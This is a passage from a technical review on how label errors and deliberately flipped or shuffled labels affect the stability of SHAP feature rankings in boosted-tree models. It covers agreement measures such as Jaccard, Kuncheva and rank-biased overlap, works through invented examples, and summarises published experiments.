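Random flips add to the existing label errors, though some correct a wrong label by accident. If the data has symmetric noise at a rate e and the analyst flips labels at a rate a, the total error rate is e + a − 2ea. For example, if 5% of the labels are already wrong, flipping 10% at random brings the total to 14%. The analyst then compares a ranking based on 5% errors with one based on 14% errors, so neither ranking comes from fully correct labels.

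### Retraining on the recorded labels

As the default settings make XGBoost's seed nearly irrelevant, the same-label runs usually need resampled rows or random sampling during training.

It helps to train models in pairs. For each pair, the analyst draws one seed and one bootstrap sample, then trains one model on the recorded labels and another on the altered ones. The difference between the two comes from the labels, while differences between models trained on the same labels in different pairs come from the seed and bootstrap sample. If the two models in a pair are typically as similar as two models trained on the same labels in different pairs, flipping the labels matters no more than changing the seed and bootstrap sample. The analyst should flip the labels before drawing the bootstrap sample, so that all copies of a row have the same label.

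### Retraining on shuffled labels

Permuted-label runs show what SHAP values look like when the features are related to the outcome only by chance. Shuffling the labels among the rows removes any other relationship but preserves the share of positives and the correlations between features.

Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, introduced a method based on such runs to correct the importance scores of random forests, which favor categorical features with many categories. They shuffled the outcome repeatedly, computed each feature's importance every time and used the results to calculate a p-value for its original importance. (The more common meaning of "permutation importance" is different: it involves shuffling one feature and measuring how much the predictions of an already trained model get worse.)

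*Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* describes a simpler version that selects the features whose original importance is higher than their importance in every shuffled run. With 20 shuffled runs, an irrelevant feature has roughly a 1 in 21 chance of passing, so about two of 45 irrelevant features would pass by luck. Altmann and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed by fitting a standard distribution, such as the normal, to the shuffled importances.

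*Conditional variable importance for random forests* points out that shuffling the outcome corresponds to a global null hypothesis, under which the outcome is independent of all the features. A feature that merely correlates with a real cause can therefore pass this test easily.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explanation methods for image classifiers by training neural networks on shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training images. They then compared the explanations with those for networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images. If an explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned about the link between images and labels. One method, Guided Backpropagation, still highlighted plausible parts of the images when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. When the researchers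 randomized a network's weights instead, some methods ranked features by absolute value much as before, but their rankings by signed value became unrelated to the original ones, which is a good reason to keep signed SHAP values as well as absolute ones.

With boosted trees, there is little doubt that TreeSHAP responds to the model, because it computes its values directly from the trees. Shuffling the labels is instead useful as a baseline for the flipped-label results. Shuffled labels don't produce a random ranking, because features with many distinct values still have an advantage. A correlation of 0.7 between the reference ranking and the rankings from flipped labels is reassuring if the reference ranking's correlation with the shuffled rankings is 0.1, but not if it is 0.6.

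The analyst also doesn't need to train until the trees fit 95% of the shuffled labels. Using the reference model's settings and number of trees shows how much importance those settings can produce from noise alone. With early stopping, training on shuffled labels may end almost at once. According to XGBoost's parameter guide, a tree without splits can still have a single leaf with a nonzero score. If no tree has a split, every SHAP value is zero and there is no ranking. Sorting software may then list the features in column order every time, which would look like perfect stability, so the analyst should record such runs as ties.

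### Altering the most influential rows

Random flips show the typical effect of label errors, but flipping the labels of a few particular rows can have a much larger effect, as in the earlier example where two flips reversed the order of A and B. An analyst can look for such rows with influence estimates, which predict how much each training row affects the model.

BoostIn, which Brophy and colleagues developed for boosted trees, estimates how much a training row influences the loss for another row. For each tree in which the two rows share a leaf, it estimates how the training row's contribution to the leaf score affects the other row's loss, and then adds up these estimates. Like LeafRefit, BoostIn assumes that the splits stay fixed.

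In one experiment on 22 datasets, Brophy and colleagues added up each training row's influence on a sample of test rows. They then altered the labels of the most influential rows in batches of 5%, up to half of the training data, and retrained after each batch. Of the eight methods they compared for choosing rows, BoostIn picked the ones whose altered labels raised the loss on other test rows the most.

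However, the rows with the most influence on the loss may have little effect on the SHAP ranking. To find out whether A stays ahead of B, the analyst needs the rows that most affect the gap between their importances. If the splits and background data stay fixed, SHAP values on the log-odds scale are a linear function of the leaf scores, so a similar calculation could estimate each flip's effect on the gap. Brophy and colleagues didn't test this calculation, and it would miss the jumps that occur when a split changes. The analyst should therefore flip a few labels at a time, retrain and estimate again. When Brophy and colleagues re-estimated influence after each deleted row, every method they tried this with chose rows whose deletion did more damage.

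A targeted search of this kind can show that changing 1% of the labels is enough to reverse a ranking, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such set of labels exists. A successful search also doesn't show that a reversal is likely, because ordinary labeling errors aren't selected for their effect on the ranking. The result matters most if someone might tamper with the labels.

Influence estimates can also help an analyst decide which labels to check by hand. Brophy and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels and counted how many flips each method found. BoostIn was among the best, but only slightly better than checking the rows with the highest loss first, which requires no influence estimates.

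## Measuring whether the top-ranked features stay the same

Two SHAP rankings can have the same top features in a different order, or the same order but with SHAP values that are smaller or have the opposite sign. No single measure of agreement covers which features are at the top, their order, and the size and sign of their values all at once, so an analyst needs several.

One invented example illustrates all the measures in this section. A model has 20 features, named A to T from highest to lowest global SHAP importance. A has an importance of 0.90, B 0.60, C 0.40, D 0.30, E 0.21, F 0.20, G 0.10 and H 0.08, and the other twelve are all below 0.01. An analyst flips some of the training labels and retrains the model. E's importance falls to 0.19 and the others stay the same, so F replaces E in fifth place.

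### Whether the top-k set is the same

The two top-five sets share four features. If c is the number of shared features, the top-k overlap and the Jaccard index are

$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{c}{k}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{c}{2k-c}$$

The overlap here is 4/5, or 0.80. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in at least one set, so it is 4/6, or 0.67.

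Neither formula allows for luck. Two random sets of k features out of M share k²/M features on average, which is 1.25 for top-five sets from 20 features. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), corrected for this by subtracting the expected number from both the observed number and the maximum:

$$\text{Kuncheva} = \frac{c - k^2/M}{k - k^2/M}$$

The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. In the example it is (4 − 1.25)/(5 − 1.25), or 0.73.

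With only 6 features, the same overlap means something different. Each top-five set leaves out one feature, so any two sets share at least four, and random sets would share 4.17 on average. Sharing four is therefore the worst possible result. Kuncheva's index is then −0.20, while the Jaccard index is still 0.67, compared with an average of 0.72 for random sets. When Kuncheva compared ten random orderings of features, the Jaccard index rose as k approached the number of features, but the corrected index stayed near zero. A smaller k is more informative with so few features, because two top-five sets can only be identical or differ by one feature.

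*An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes the Jaccard and Kuncheva measures as the most widely accepted for comparing feature subsets. Both are sensitive to where the analyst cuts the list. E's importance fell by only 0.02, yet the top-five set changed, while the sets would have been identical at k = 4 or k = 6. Choosing k at a clear gap in the reference importances, such as the one between D and E, or reporting several values of k is safer. The analyst should make this choice before seeing any altered-label results, to avoid picking the k that looks best.

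### Whether the order is the same

Spearman's correlation uses d, the difference between a feature's two ranks. Kendall's correlation counts the pairs of features that have the same order in both rankings (concordant) and the pairs that have opposite orders (discordant). Without ties, the formulas are

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{M(M^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{M(M-1)/2}$$

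Both give every position in the list the same weight. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top. It compares the first feature in each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and takes a weighted average of the overlaps. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use the version

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{M} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^M$$

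where A_ℓ is the share of the first ℓ features that the two lists have in common, and p is 1 − 1/M, or 0.95 with 20 features. The table applies the measures to four possible changes in the example. The last row is an average over random shuffles.

| Change in the ranking | Jaccard, top 5 | Kuncheva, top 5 | Spearman | Kendall | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and F swap places | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
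| A and B swap places | 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.950 |
| The top five reverse their order | 1 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.895 | 0.862 |
| The twelve near-zero features shuffle | 1 | 1 | 0.785 | 0.653 | 0.953 |

Shuffling twelve irrelevant features lowers Spearman's and Kendall's correlations much more than reversing the order of the five most important features. RBO falls more for the reversal, but with p = 0.95 the first five positions carry only 23% of its weight. With p = 0.8 they carry 67%, and RBO is 0.53 for the reversal and 0.97 for the shuffle. An RBO score therefore means little unless the analyst also reports p.

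Near-zero features can also inflate a correlation. In the freight study, Balfaqih and Arief compared the average rankings of six models. The correlations ran from 0.83 to 0.98 because most of the 47 features barely mattered in any of the models, but the top-five sets had an average Jaccard index of only 0.44. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which applied TreeSHAP to models of students' learning, found a milder case. On one dataset, the Spearman correlations between models trained on different parts of the data were above 0.99, but the top-five sets still changed occasionally.

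A top-ten comparison misses rank changes in the middle of the list, which is a problem only if someone wants to draw conclusions about the features there. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models of credit card default and found that ranks were stable at the top and bottom but not in between. One feature describing a customer's repayment status had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

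### Whether the SHAP values have the same size and sign

Ranks hide how far the values moved. For feature j, the average change over n rows is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\bigl|\tilde\phi_j^{(r)} - \phi_j^{(r)}\bigr|$$

where the tilde marks the retrained model. Suppose E's SHAP value is +0.21 for half the rows and −0.21 for the others, and moves to +0.19 and −0.19. The average change is 0.02, about 10% of E's importance.

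Sign agreement is the share of rows in which a feature's SHAP value has the same sign in both models. It is 100% for E here. If E's effect had reversed, so that the +0.21 rows had −0.19, its importance and rank would be the same as before, but the average change would be 0.40 and the sign agreement 0%. Rows where both values are close to zero are best left out, since their signs are mostly due to chance.

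Symmetric label noise can shrink all SHAP values on the probability scale by the same factor, so a change in their size doesn't always mean the explanation has changed. Dividing each model's SHAP values by its total importance before comparing them removes this shrinkage.

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, combine size and rank in one score, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES). For a row x and K slightly altered copies of it, the score is

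$$\text{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right)$$

The weight w_j is inversely proportional to the feature's rank in the original explanation, so with 20 features the top five carry 63.5% of the total weight. A score of 1 means no feature changed rank.

Văduva and colleagues tested the index on datasets of telephone customers, loan applicants and employees. They trained random forests, XGBoost and two other boosting programs, with and without synthetic extra rows to balance the classes. For each of 100 test rows, they made 20 copies with random noise of about 3% in the numerical features and computed TreeSHAP values for each copy. Random forests had the highest average score, 0.93, and XGBoost had the lowest, 0.85. The labels and the model stayed the same for every copy, so these scores don't directly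 measure the effect of label noise.

The researchers also compared CIES with a version that weights all features equally. CIES gave significantly higher scores in all 24 combinations of dataset, model and balancing. The researchers take this as evidence that CIES discriminates better, but the test only shows that the two measures give different scores. The equal-weight version ranked the four kinds of model in the same order and separated them more widely, with a gap of 0.13 between the best and worst average scores, compared with 0.08 for CIES.

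An analyst can adapt the formula to label noise by retraining the model K times and using each retrained model's SHAP values for the same row in place of the noisy copies. In the example, when E falls to 0.19, a row whose absolute SHAP values match the global importances would score about 0.997.

### When values barely move but the top features change

Hwang and colleagues studied explanation multiplicity, their term for how much SHAP explanations of the same row vary when an analyst repeats the whole procedure. In one case, a neural network gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Two runs of SHAP on that same network produced top-three lists with no feature in common.

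To separate the sources of variation, they first changed the training seed while keeping the explanation settings fixed, then changed the background rows while keeping the model fixed. They did five runs for each source, which gave ten pairs of explanations per row. They used four datasets and five kinds of model, including XGBoost. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two datasets with under 1,000 rows, while the explanation step caused more on the two with about 45,000 rows. The separation is imperfect because they estimated SHAP values by sampling, and their seeds didn't control all of the sampling. Using TreeSHAP with fixed background rows removes the variation from the explanation step.

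The study also asks how much disagreement is a lot, and uses two random reference models to answer. For the size of the change, a Dirichlet distribution divides a fixed total of attribution randomly among the features, with a few of them getting most of it on average. For rankings, a Mallows model starts from one central ranking π₀ and disturbs it:

$$P(\pi) \propto q^{\,d(\pi,\pi_0)}$$

Here d is the number of feature pairs in the opposite order, and q sets how quickly larger disturbances become unlikely. The researchers varied q from 0.3 to 0.5, then counted how often two real explanations differed by more than the lowest reference value.

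Almost no pairs of SHAP explanations counted as different when compared by the straight-line distance between their values. When compared by their sets of top three features, between 10% and 65% of pairs differed on a large credit dataset, depending on the model and on which of three methods was used to choose the background rows. For one type of neural network on this dataset, even the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons when the background rows were random.

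The contrast comes partly from the thresholds. Replacing one feature in a top-three set lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 0.5, which is past the ranking threshold, so any change to the set counts. The size threshold is far more lenient. It is about 0.125 under the Dirichlet formula for the credit dataset's ten features, whereas explanations using random background rows differed from those using all the training rows by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average. Hwang and colleagues also chose the settings of both reference models to match the variation they had seen. The basic finding doesn't depend on the thresholds, though. When importances are close together, tiny changes in value can replace a top feature, as with E and F.

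The results also depended on k. For the same type of neural network on a smaller credit dataset, the share of comparisons past the threshold was 14% for the top two features, 26% for the top three, 36% for the top four and 46% for the top five. These figures are averages over four ways of choosing background rows.

Hwang and colleagues did not alter labels. Runs with permuted labels are a better reference than a Mallows model for checking stability under altered labels, because they use the dataset being tested.

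### A decision rule

A decision rule can compare agreement under altered labels with agreement under same-label retraining and under permuted labels. All the results and thresholds in the following example are invented. An analyst has trained 50 models of each kind and compared each one's top-five set with the reference set, A to E:

| Training labels | Mean Kuncheva index | Runs sharing at least 4 | A | B | C | D | E | F |
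|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same labels | 0.90 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 66% | 34% |
| 5% flipped | 0.86 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 90% | 58% | 44% |
| 10% flipped | 0.64 | 60% | 100% | 94% | 78% | 54% | 40% | 42% |
| Shuffled | 0.09 | 4% | 40% | 36% | 32% | 28% | 22% | 24% |

The columns for A to F show how often each feature was in the top five. Before starting, the analyst decided to call the top-five set stable at a given noise level if it met three conditions:

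1. The same-label mean is at least 0.75.
2. The altered-label mean is no more than 0.10 below the same-label mean.
3. Fewer than 5% of the shuffled-label runs share as many features with the reference as the median altered-label run does.

The set passes at 5% noise. At 10% it fails the second condition, with a drop of 0.26, although it still agrees with the reference far better than a set from shuffled labels would. If it had failed the first condition, the ranking would have been too unstable to test the effect of label noise, and the analyst would have needed a smaller k or SHAP values averaged over several models.

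The results for individual features are more informative than the overall verdict. E is in the top five in only 66% of the same-label runs, so its place is doubtful even when the labels are unchanged. D looks stable under same-label retraining, but its rate falls to 54% when 10% of the labels are flipped, which makes it the feature most dependent on correct labels. If the analyst requires a rate of at least 90%, A to D qualify when 5% of the labels are flipped, but only A and B qualify at 10%. With 50 runs, an observed rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from 78% to 97%.

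Pau and colleagues used the same basic comparison for feature selection methods. They scored each noisy selection against the original with Kuncheva's index and averaged the scores over the draws. Comparing the altered-label runs only with one another can mislead, because errors that follow a pattern, such as the missed diagnoses in the earlier medical records example, can push every run toward the same wrong ranking.

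Agreement among the runs is still worth reporting, as a separate number. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, show how to compute it from the selection rates alone. If feature j is in the top k in a share f_j of R runs, then

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{\frac{R}{R-1}\sum_j f_j(1-f_j)}{k(1-k/M)}$$

With a fixed k, this equals the average Kuncheva index over all pairs of runs. If features A to D are in the top five in all 50 runs, E is in 30 and F is in the other 20, the stability is 0.87. Nogueira and colleagues use a scale from research on agreement between human raters, where values above 0.75 are excellent and values below 0.40 are poor. The scale does not account for how much the ranking varies when the labels stay the same, so the same-label runs are a better guide.

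### Treating near ties as groups

In the example, most of the disagreement at 5% noise comes from E and F changing places. Reporting "A to D, then E or F" is more accurate than reporting a top five that will often change.

Near ties are common among correlated features. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the breast cancer data and examined pairs of measurements correlated at 0.96 or higher. The worst perimeter and worst area, both measures of cell nucleus size, changed order in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. Three other pairs changed order in 28% to 42% of comparisons. When features carry nearly the same information, the analyst can add their SHAP values within each row and rank the group as one feature.

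*Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) instead changes the agreement measure so that replacing a feature with a similar one lowers the score less. The adjusted measures gave very different results from the unadjusted one across all 16,384 ways of selecting two sets from seven features. The only measure without a correction for chance also differed strongly from the rest, so that correction is still needed when a measure allows for similar features.

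The analyst has to define the feature groups from the reference data or the same-label runs. If the analyst instead merges features that swapped ranks after the labels were flipped, almost any ranking will look stable.

Statistical tests can help decide which features count as tied. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) test every pair of features for a difference in importance, correcting for the number of tests. A feature's best possible rank is one more than the number of features significantly above it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of features minus the number significantly below it. The top-k set contains every feature whose best possible rank is k or better, so it can have more than k members. If the tests couldn't separate E from F, the top-five set would have six members. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes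 one procedure for finding how many of the top ranks are statistically significant and another for checking a top-k set regardless of order.

### What the intervals cover

An interval covers only the variation from the step that the analyst repeated. Neuhof and Benjamini keep the model fixed, so their intervals cover the choice of rows to explain. That choice can change the ranking. For an XGBoost model of bike rentals, samples of 50 rows gave one ranking 69% of the time and another 29% of the time. But a ranking that is stable across explained rows can still change when the model is retrained. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) reports agreement of 0.99 for an XGBoost fraud model, where 1 means identical rankings, and calls the result suitable for regulatory documentation. The figure comes from 30 resamples of the test rows, so it doesn't show how much retraining would change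 the ranking.

Adding noise draws likewise doesn't show how stable the top-ranked features would be in a new sample of patients. In the invented results for 5% noise, the 95% interval for the mean Kuncheva index is about 0.81 to 0.90 with 50 runs. With 5,000 runs it would be a tenth as wide, but every run would still flip labels in the same rows. Resampling the rows as well as flipping the labels gives some idea of how the results would vary between samples, although even a bootstrap can't reveal kinds of patients that the dataset lacks.

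The interval for the mean also doesn't show how much individual runs vary. A real dataset has one particular set of errors, so the 6% of runs that kept only three of the five features matter more to its owner than a precise average. A test on average importances has a similar problem. With enough runs, E's average importance could be significantly higher than F's even if E ranked below F in 40% of retrained models.

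Pairs of runs aren't independent, so treating the 1,225 pairs from 50 runs as separate observations would make the interval far too narrow. Nogueira and colleagues provide a variance formula based on the number of runs, and a test for whether two sets of runs differ in stability. The test adds the two variances, which suits independent sets of runs. If the analyst trained the models in pairs, resampling whole pairs is better.

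### Changes in individual explanations

Global importance is an average over rows, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose feature B's SHAP value has a magnitude of 0.60 for every patient, and after retraining it is 0.90 for half of them and 0.30 for the other half. B's importance is still 0.60 and its rank doesn't change, but its magnitude has changed by half for every patient.

If SHAP will be used to explain individual decisions, the analyst should compute agreement for each row and report the worst rows as well as the average. In experiments by Văduva and colleagues, one boosted model of employee resignations had an average CIES of 0.70, but scores for individual employees ranged from 0 to 0.89.

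Hwang and colleagues suggest listing, for each row, every feature's range of ranks and how often it was in the top three. For the loan applicant with the 94% predicted risk, savings status ranged from first to fourth and credit history from third to eleventh. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features were each in the top three in at least four runs.

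## What experiments with altered labels have found

No published experiment appears to have altered some of the recorded labels, retrained a boosted tree model and compared its SHAP rankings before and after. Some experiments use XGBoost and SHAP but draw new data instead of altering labels, while others alter labels but train different models or measure importance in other ways.

### Noisier outcomes with XGBoost and SHAP

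Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, came closest to testing how altered labels affect SHAP attributions. They simulated a numerical outcome with varying amounts of random noise, trained XGBoost on it and computed each feature's share of the total SHAP importance.

Only three of the six features affected the outcome. When the binary feature X6 was 0, the average outcome was 1 or 2, depending on X4. When X6 was 1, it was 3 or 4, depending on X5. The outcome varied randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 or 2. With 5,000 rows, the average SHAP shares over 2,000 repetitions were:

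| Feature | Distinct values | True effect | Share, noise SD 1 | Share, noise SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X6 | 2 | large | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| X4 | many | small | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| X5 | about 10 | small | 13.6% | 11.5% |
| X1, X2 and X3 (each) | many | none | 6.6% | 10.6% |

The average order is correct at both noise levels, but X5's lead over the irrelevant features shrinks from seven percentage points to less than one. Dunn and colleagues report only averages, which don't show how often an irrelevant feature ranked above X5 in a single run. With such a small gap, this probably happened often.

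The noise averages zero, so a model with unlimited data would have the same SHAP values at both noise levels. The change must therefore come from trees fitting chance variation. This favors features with many distinct values, as it did in the random forests that Zhu and colleagues tested. That may be why X4 kept its share while X5 lost some, although their true effects are almost equal.

Doubling the noise is a harsh test. It is equivalent to adding an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.7 to the less noisy outcome, whose own standard deviation is about 1.5. The maximum share of variance that any model could explain falls from 57% to 25%. Each repetition used new rows, so the experiment shows the average effect of noisier labels but not how far the ranking for one particular dataset would move.

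Dunn and colleagues conclude that XGBoost is ineffective for feature selection, with or without SHAP. Part of their case compares the SHAP shares of X6, X4 and X5 with true importances of 80%, 10% and 10%, but the two are on different scales. The true importances are shares of explained variance, which depend on squared differences, while SHAP importance averages absolute differences. Even a perfect model would give these features SHAP shares of about 68%, 15% and 16%. XGBoost's shares at the lower noise level are close to these, at 65%, 18% and 17%, if the irrelevant features are left out.

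The credit given to irrelevant features is a problem, however. Their combined share rose from 20% to 32% when the noise doubled. Single decision trees, pruned to remove weak splits, gave these features almost no credit at either noise level. The best of these trees came from Optimal Trees, a method developed by the researchers' own company, Interpretable AI.

Label noise does not cause all of the importance that SHAP gives to irrelevant features. In a second experiment, random trees that used three of seven features generated the labels without error. SHAP still gave the other four features some importance, even with 5,000 rows. Positive SHAP importance for an irrelevant feature is therefore not by itself a sign of wrong labels.

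### Inverted labels in single trees and forests

Ayad and colleagues altered labels in their two-feature experiment, but their models did not use boosting. In the NOT datasets described earlier, the first feature alone determined the label. The researchers also created XOR datasets, in which the label depended on whether exactly one of the two features was "on", so a model needed both. After inverting 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels, they computed TreeSHAP values, among other explanations, for decision trees. They also applied SHAP to random forests on four real datasets, but did not alter those labels.

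The researchers describe the SHAP results mostly in qualitative terms. Inverting labels lowered the importance of both features under every explanation method, as the shrinkage formula predicts for SHAP. In the NOT datasets, the estimates from SHAP and Tree Interpreter, another explanation method, varied the most. In the XOR datasets, SHAP consistently favored one feature, although the researchers considered both equally important. They don't report how often inverting labels reversed SHAP's order of the two features, which is needed to test ranking stability.

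LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar rows, was among the methods least affected by the noise. But it gave both features similar importance even in the NOT datasets, where only one of them mattered, so there was little distinction between them for the noise to obscure.

The study also scores the explanations against a "true" importance, which it calculates incorrectly when labels are noisy. In the NOT datasets, the first feature has a true importance of 1 without noise. When a share ε of the labels is inverted, the study multiplies this importance by ε, giving 0.25 at 25% noise and 0.5 at 50%. The feature would thus become more important as noise increased, even though the labels are random at 50%. On the probability scale, the multiplier should be 1−2ε, which gives 0.5 at 25% noise and 0 at 50%.

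Ayad and colleagues rescaled the estimated importances of the two features to add up to 1. If they rescaled the true values in the same way, ε cancels out and the mistake didn't affect the scores. If they didn't, even a perfect explanation would have been scored as inaccurate whenever the labels were noisy. This uncertainty makes the scores poor evidence of how label noise affects SHAP's accuracy.

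The models' built-in importances, which measure how much each feature's splits improve the separation of the classes, are easier to interpret. These aren't SHAP values. For random forests on the NOT datasets, the first feature's share of the total was:

| Correlation between the features | No labels inverted | 25% inverted | 50% inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 77% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 80% | 50% |
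| 0.9 | 61% | 63% | 53% |

The relevant feature still ranks above the irrelevant one when a quarter of the labels are inverted. Raising the correlation between the two features to 0.9 reduces the relevant feature's share of the attribution far more than inverting those labels does. However, with one strong feature and one irrelevant one, only very heavy label noise could be expected to change the ranking.

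### A simulation that included gradient boosting

Kranas, Paxinou and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Digital Phenotyping for Personalized Risk Stratification in Internet Gaming Disorder*, flipped labels at more realistic rates. They simulated 1,000 video game players with four features and labeled the 20% with the highest risk scores as positive. They then flipped equal numbers of positives and negatives, changing 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of all labels, and trained a random forest, a logistic regression and a gradient boosting model at each rate.

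They checked the importance ranking only for the random forest, and they did not use SHAP. They used the forest's built-in importance and permutation importance, which is measured by shuffling one feature in the test rows. The rate at which players switched between applications had the highest built-in importance at every noise level. It also had the highest permutation importance, except at 10% noise, where the share of gaming done late at night ranked first.

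This was an easy test in most respects. The simulated risk score gave application switching a weight of 1.05 and late-night gaming 0.85, but average session length only 0.15 and sessions per week 0.05. At 5% noise, the first two features had 85% of the built-in importance, so the other two were unlikely to rank first. The researchers also compared only the top feature across noise levels, so they would have missed any changes lower in the ranking.

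The order of the top two features was less certain. At 5% noise, their permutation importances were 0.088 and 0.081, each with a standard deviation above 0.02 across shuffles. The swap at 10% noise may reflect only this near tie. Kranas and colleagues used one random seed at each noise level, so their results can't show how often different label flips would cause a swap.

Performance fell sharply in all three models. The researchers measured it by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive a higher risk than a randomly chosen negative. At 20% noise, the AUC was 0.670 for the random forest and 0.673 for gradient boosting. But they flipped the labels before separating the training and test rows, so the test labels were wrong too. If the flips are random within each class, the AUC measured on the recorded labels is

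$$\text{AUC}_{\text{recorded}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-\pi_1-\pi_0)\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where π₁ is the share of recorded positives that are false and π₀ is the share of recorded negatives that are really positive. The last column below shows the AUC that the random forest would have received if its predictions had stayed as good as they were without noise:

| Labels flipped | False among recorded positives | Reported AUC | AUC expected from wrong test labels alone |
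|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| 10% | 25% | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| 15% | 37.5% | 0.750 | 0.760 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.670 | 0.684 |

Wrong test labels can account for almost the entire decline. The forest may have learned nearly the same risk order at every noise level, even when half the recorded positives were false. Permutation importance also depends on the test labels, so errors in them could have contributed to the swap at 10%. SHAP importance doesn't use test labels, so it would not have this problem.

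### Feature selection on datasets with swapped labels

Pau and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on label errors and feature rankings, although they did not train boosted trees or compute SHAP values. They tested seven feature selection methods on eight datasets: three of news articles, three of gene activity, one of protein measurements and one of voice recordings. They applied their label-swapping scheme to 10% or 20% of the positives, five times for each training set, and computed Kuncheva's index for subsets containing 0.5% to 10% of all features.

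Of the four methods tested on the news articles, correlation with the label and information gain (how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label) gave the most stable selections. Doubling the noise hardly changed the stability of either. Gain ratio, which adjusts information gain for the number of values a feature has, was less stable, especially for small subsets. One Rule, which ranks each feature by how well it predicts the label on its own, was also less stable, but it did better for small subsets than for large ones.

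The differences were larger on the gene datasets, which have about 7,000 features but fewer than 100 samples. Two methods ranked features by their weights in a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes using all the features together. Their stability was consistently below 0.4, meaning that more than half of the selected features changed on average when some labels were wrong. This happened even at the lower noise level, where the researchers altered about four of 57 training labels in the leukemia dataset and about two of 76 in the lung cancer dataset. ReliefF, which scores features by comparing each sample with its nearest neighbors, was much more stable.

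Boosted trees could resemble either group. The first split in XGBoost compares features one at a time on all the rows, much as information gain does, which suggests that it would still use a strong feature after the labels are altered. The gain of later splits depends on the errors left by earlier trees, just as a weight in a support vector machine depends on the other features. The experiment can't show which effect would dominate in a SHAP ranking.

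Unstable feature selection didn't always make predictions much less accurate. Pau and colleagues trained random forests on the selected features and tested them on correct labels. On the protein dataset, selection by support vector machine was among the least stable. Yet with one of the two support vector machine methods, the forest's F-measure, which combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell only from 0.99 to 0.97 at the lower noise level. Many of the features apparently carried similar information, so a different selection could predict almost equally well. On one of the news datasets, the F-measure with features selected by gain ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.51 at the lower noise level and to 0.17 at the higher one.

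Researchers were testing how label noise affects feature rankings before SHAP was introduced. Altidor, Khoshgoftaar and Napolitano (2012), in *Measuring stability of feature ranking techniques*, compared 17 ranking methods on nine real datasets with class noise. They found that some methods were inherently more sensitive than others and that sample size and class imbalance could affect stability. *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers* (2020) lists feature ranking and interpretability among the less obvious things that label noise can harm, and notes that both matter in fraud detection.

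### What wrong labels do to boosted trees' accuracy

Research on accuracy is much more extensive. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, tested 22 kinds of classifier, including XGBoost, on 15 datasets with up to 50% of the labels flipped. For CatBoost, another boosting program, the results averaged over the datasets were:

| Random flips | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.840 |
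| 10% and 20% | 84.9% | 0.819 |
| 30% and 40% | 83.6% | 0.788 |

Accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points at the highest noise levels, while AUC falls by 0.052. Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold between the classes, but AUC can also change when rows on the same side of the threshold change order. SHAP values depend on the size of every prediction, so a steady accuracy is even weaker evidence that they are stable than a steady AUC would be.

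Jackson and colleagues found that CatBoost lost more accuracy on datasets with more columns. The correlation was 0.75 in absolute value, which fits the idea that extra features give trees more chances to fit wrong labels. However, they calculated 40 such correlations from at most 15 datasets each, so a few could look significant by chance.

*Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) also found gradient boosting robust, but its random forest lost accuracy almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were flipped. Eisenbürger and colleagues found that label noise reduced boosted trees' accuracy much more on the noisy training labels than on clean test labels. As in the gaming simulation, wrong labels in the scoring data can make a model look worse than it is.

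Label errors concentrated in one group reduced model performance more than random errors did. Jackson and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels within a subgroup, mostly in one direction, which changed about 7% of all labels on average. In a hypertension dataset, for example, they changed positive labels to negative only among poor people, and CatBoost's accuracy fell more sharply than when they flipped the same share of labels at random. XGBoost was the boosting program most robust to this kind of noise, but the AUC of a transformer, a type of neural network, fell by a third less on average.

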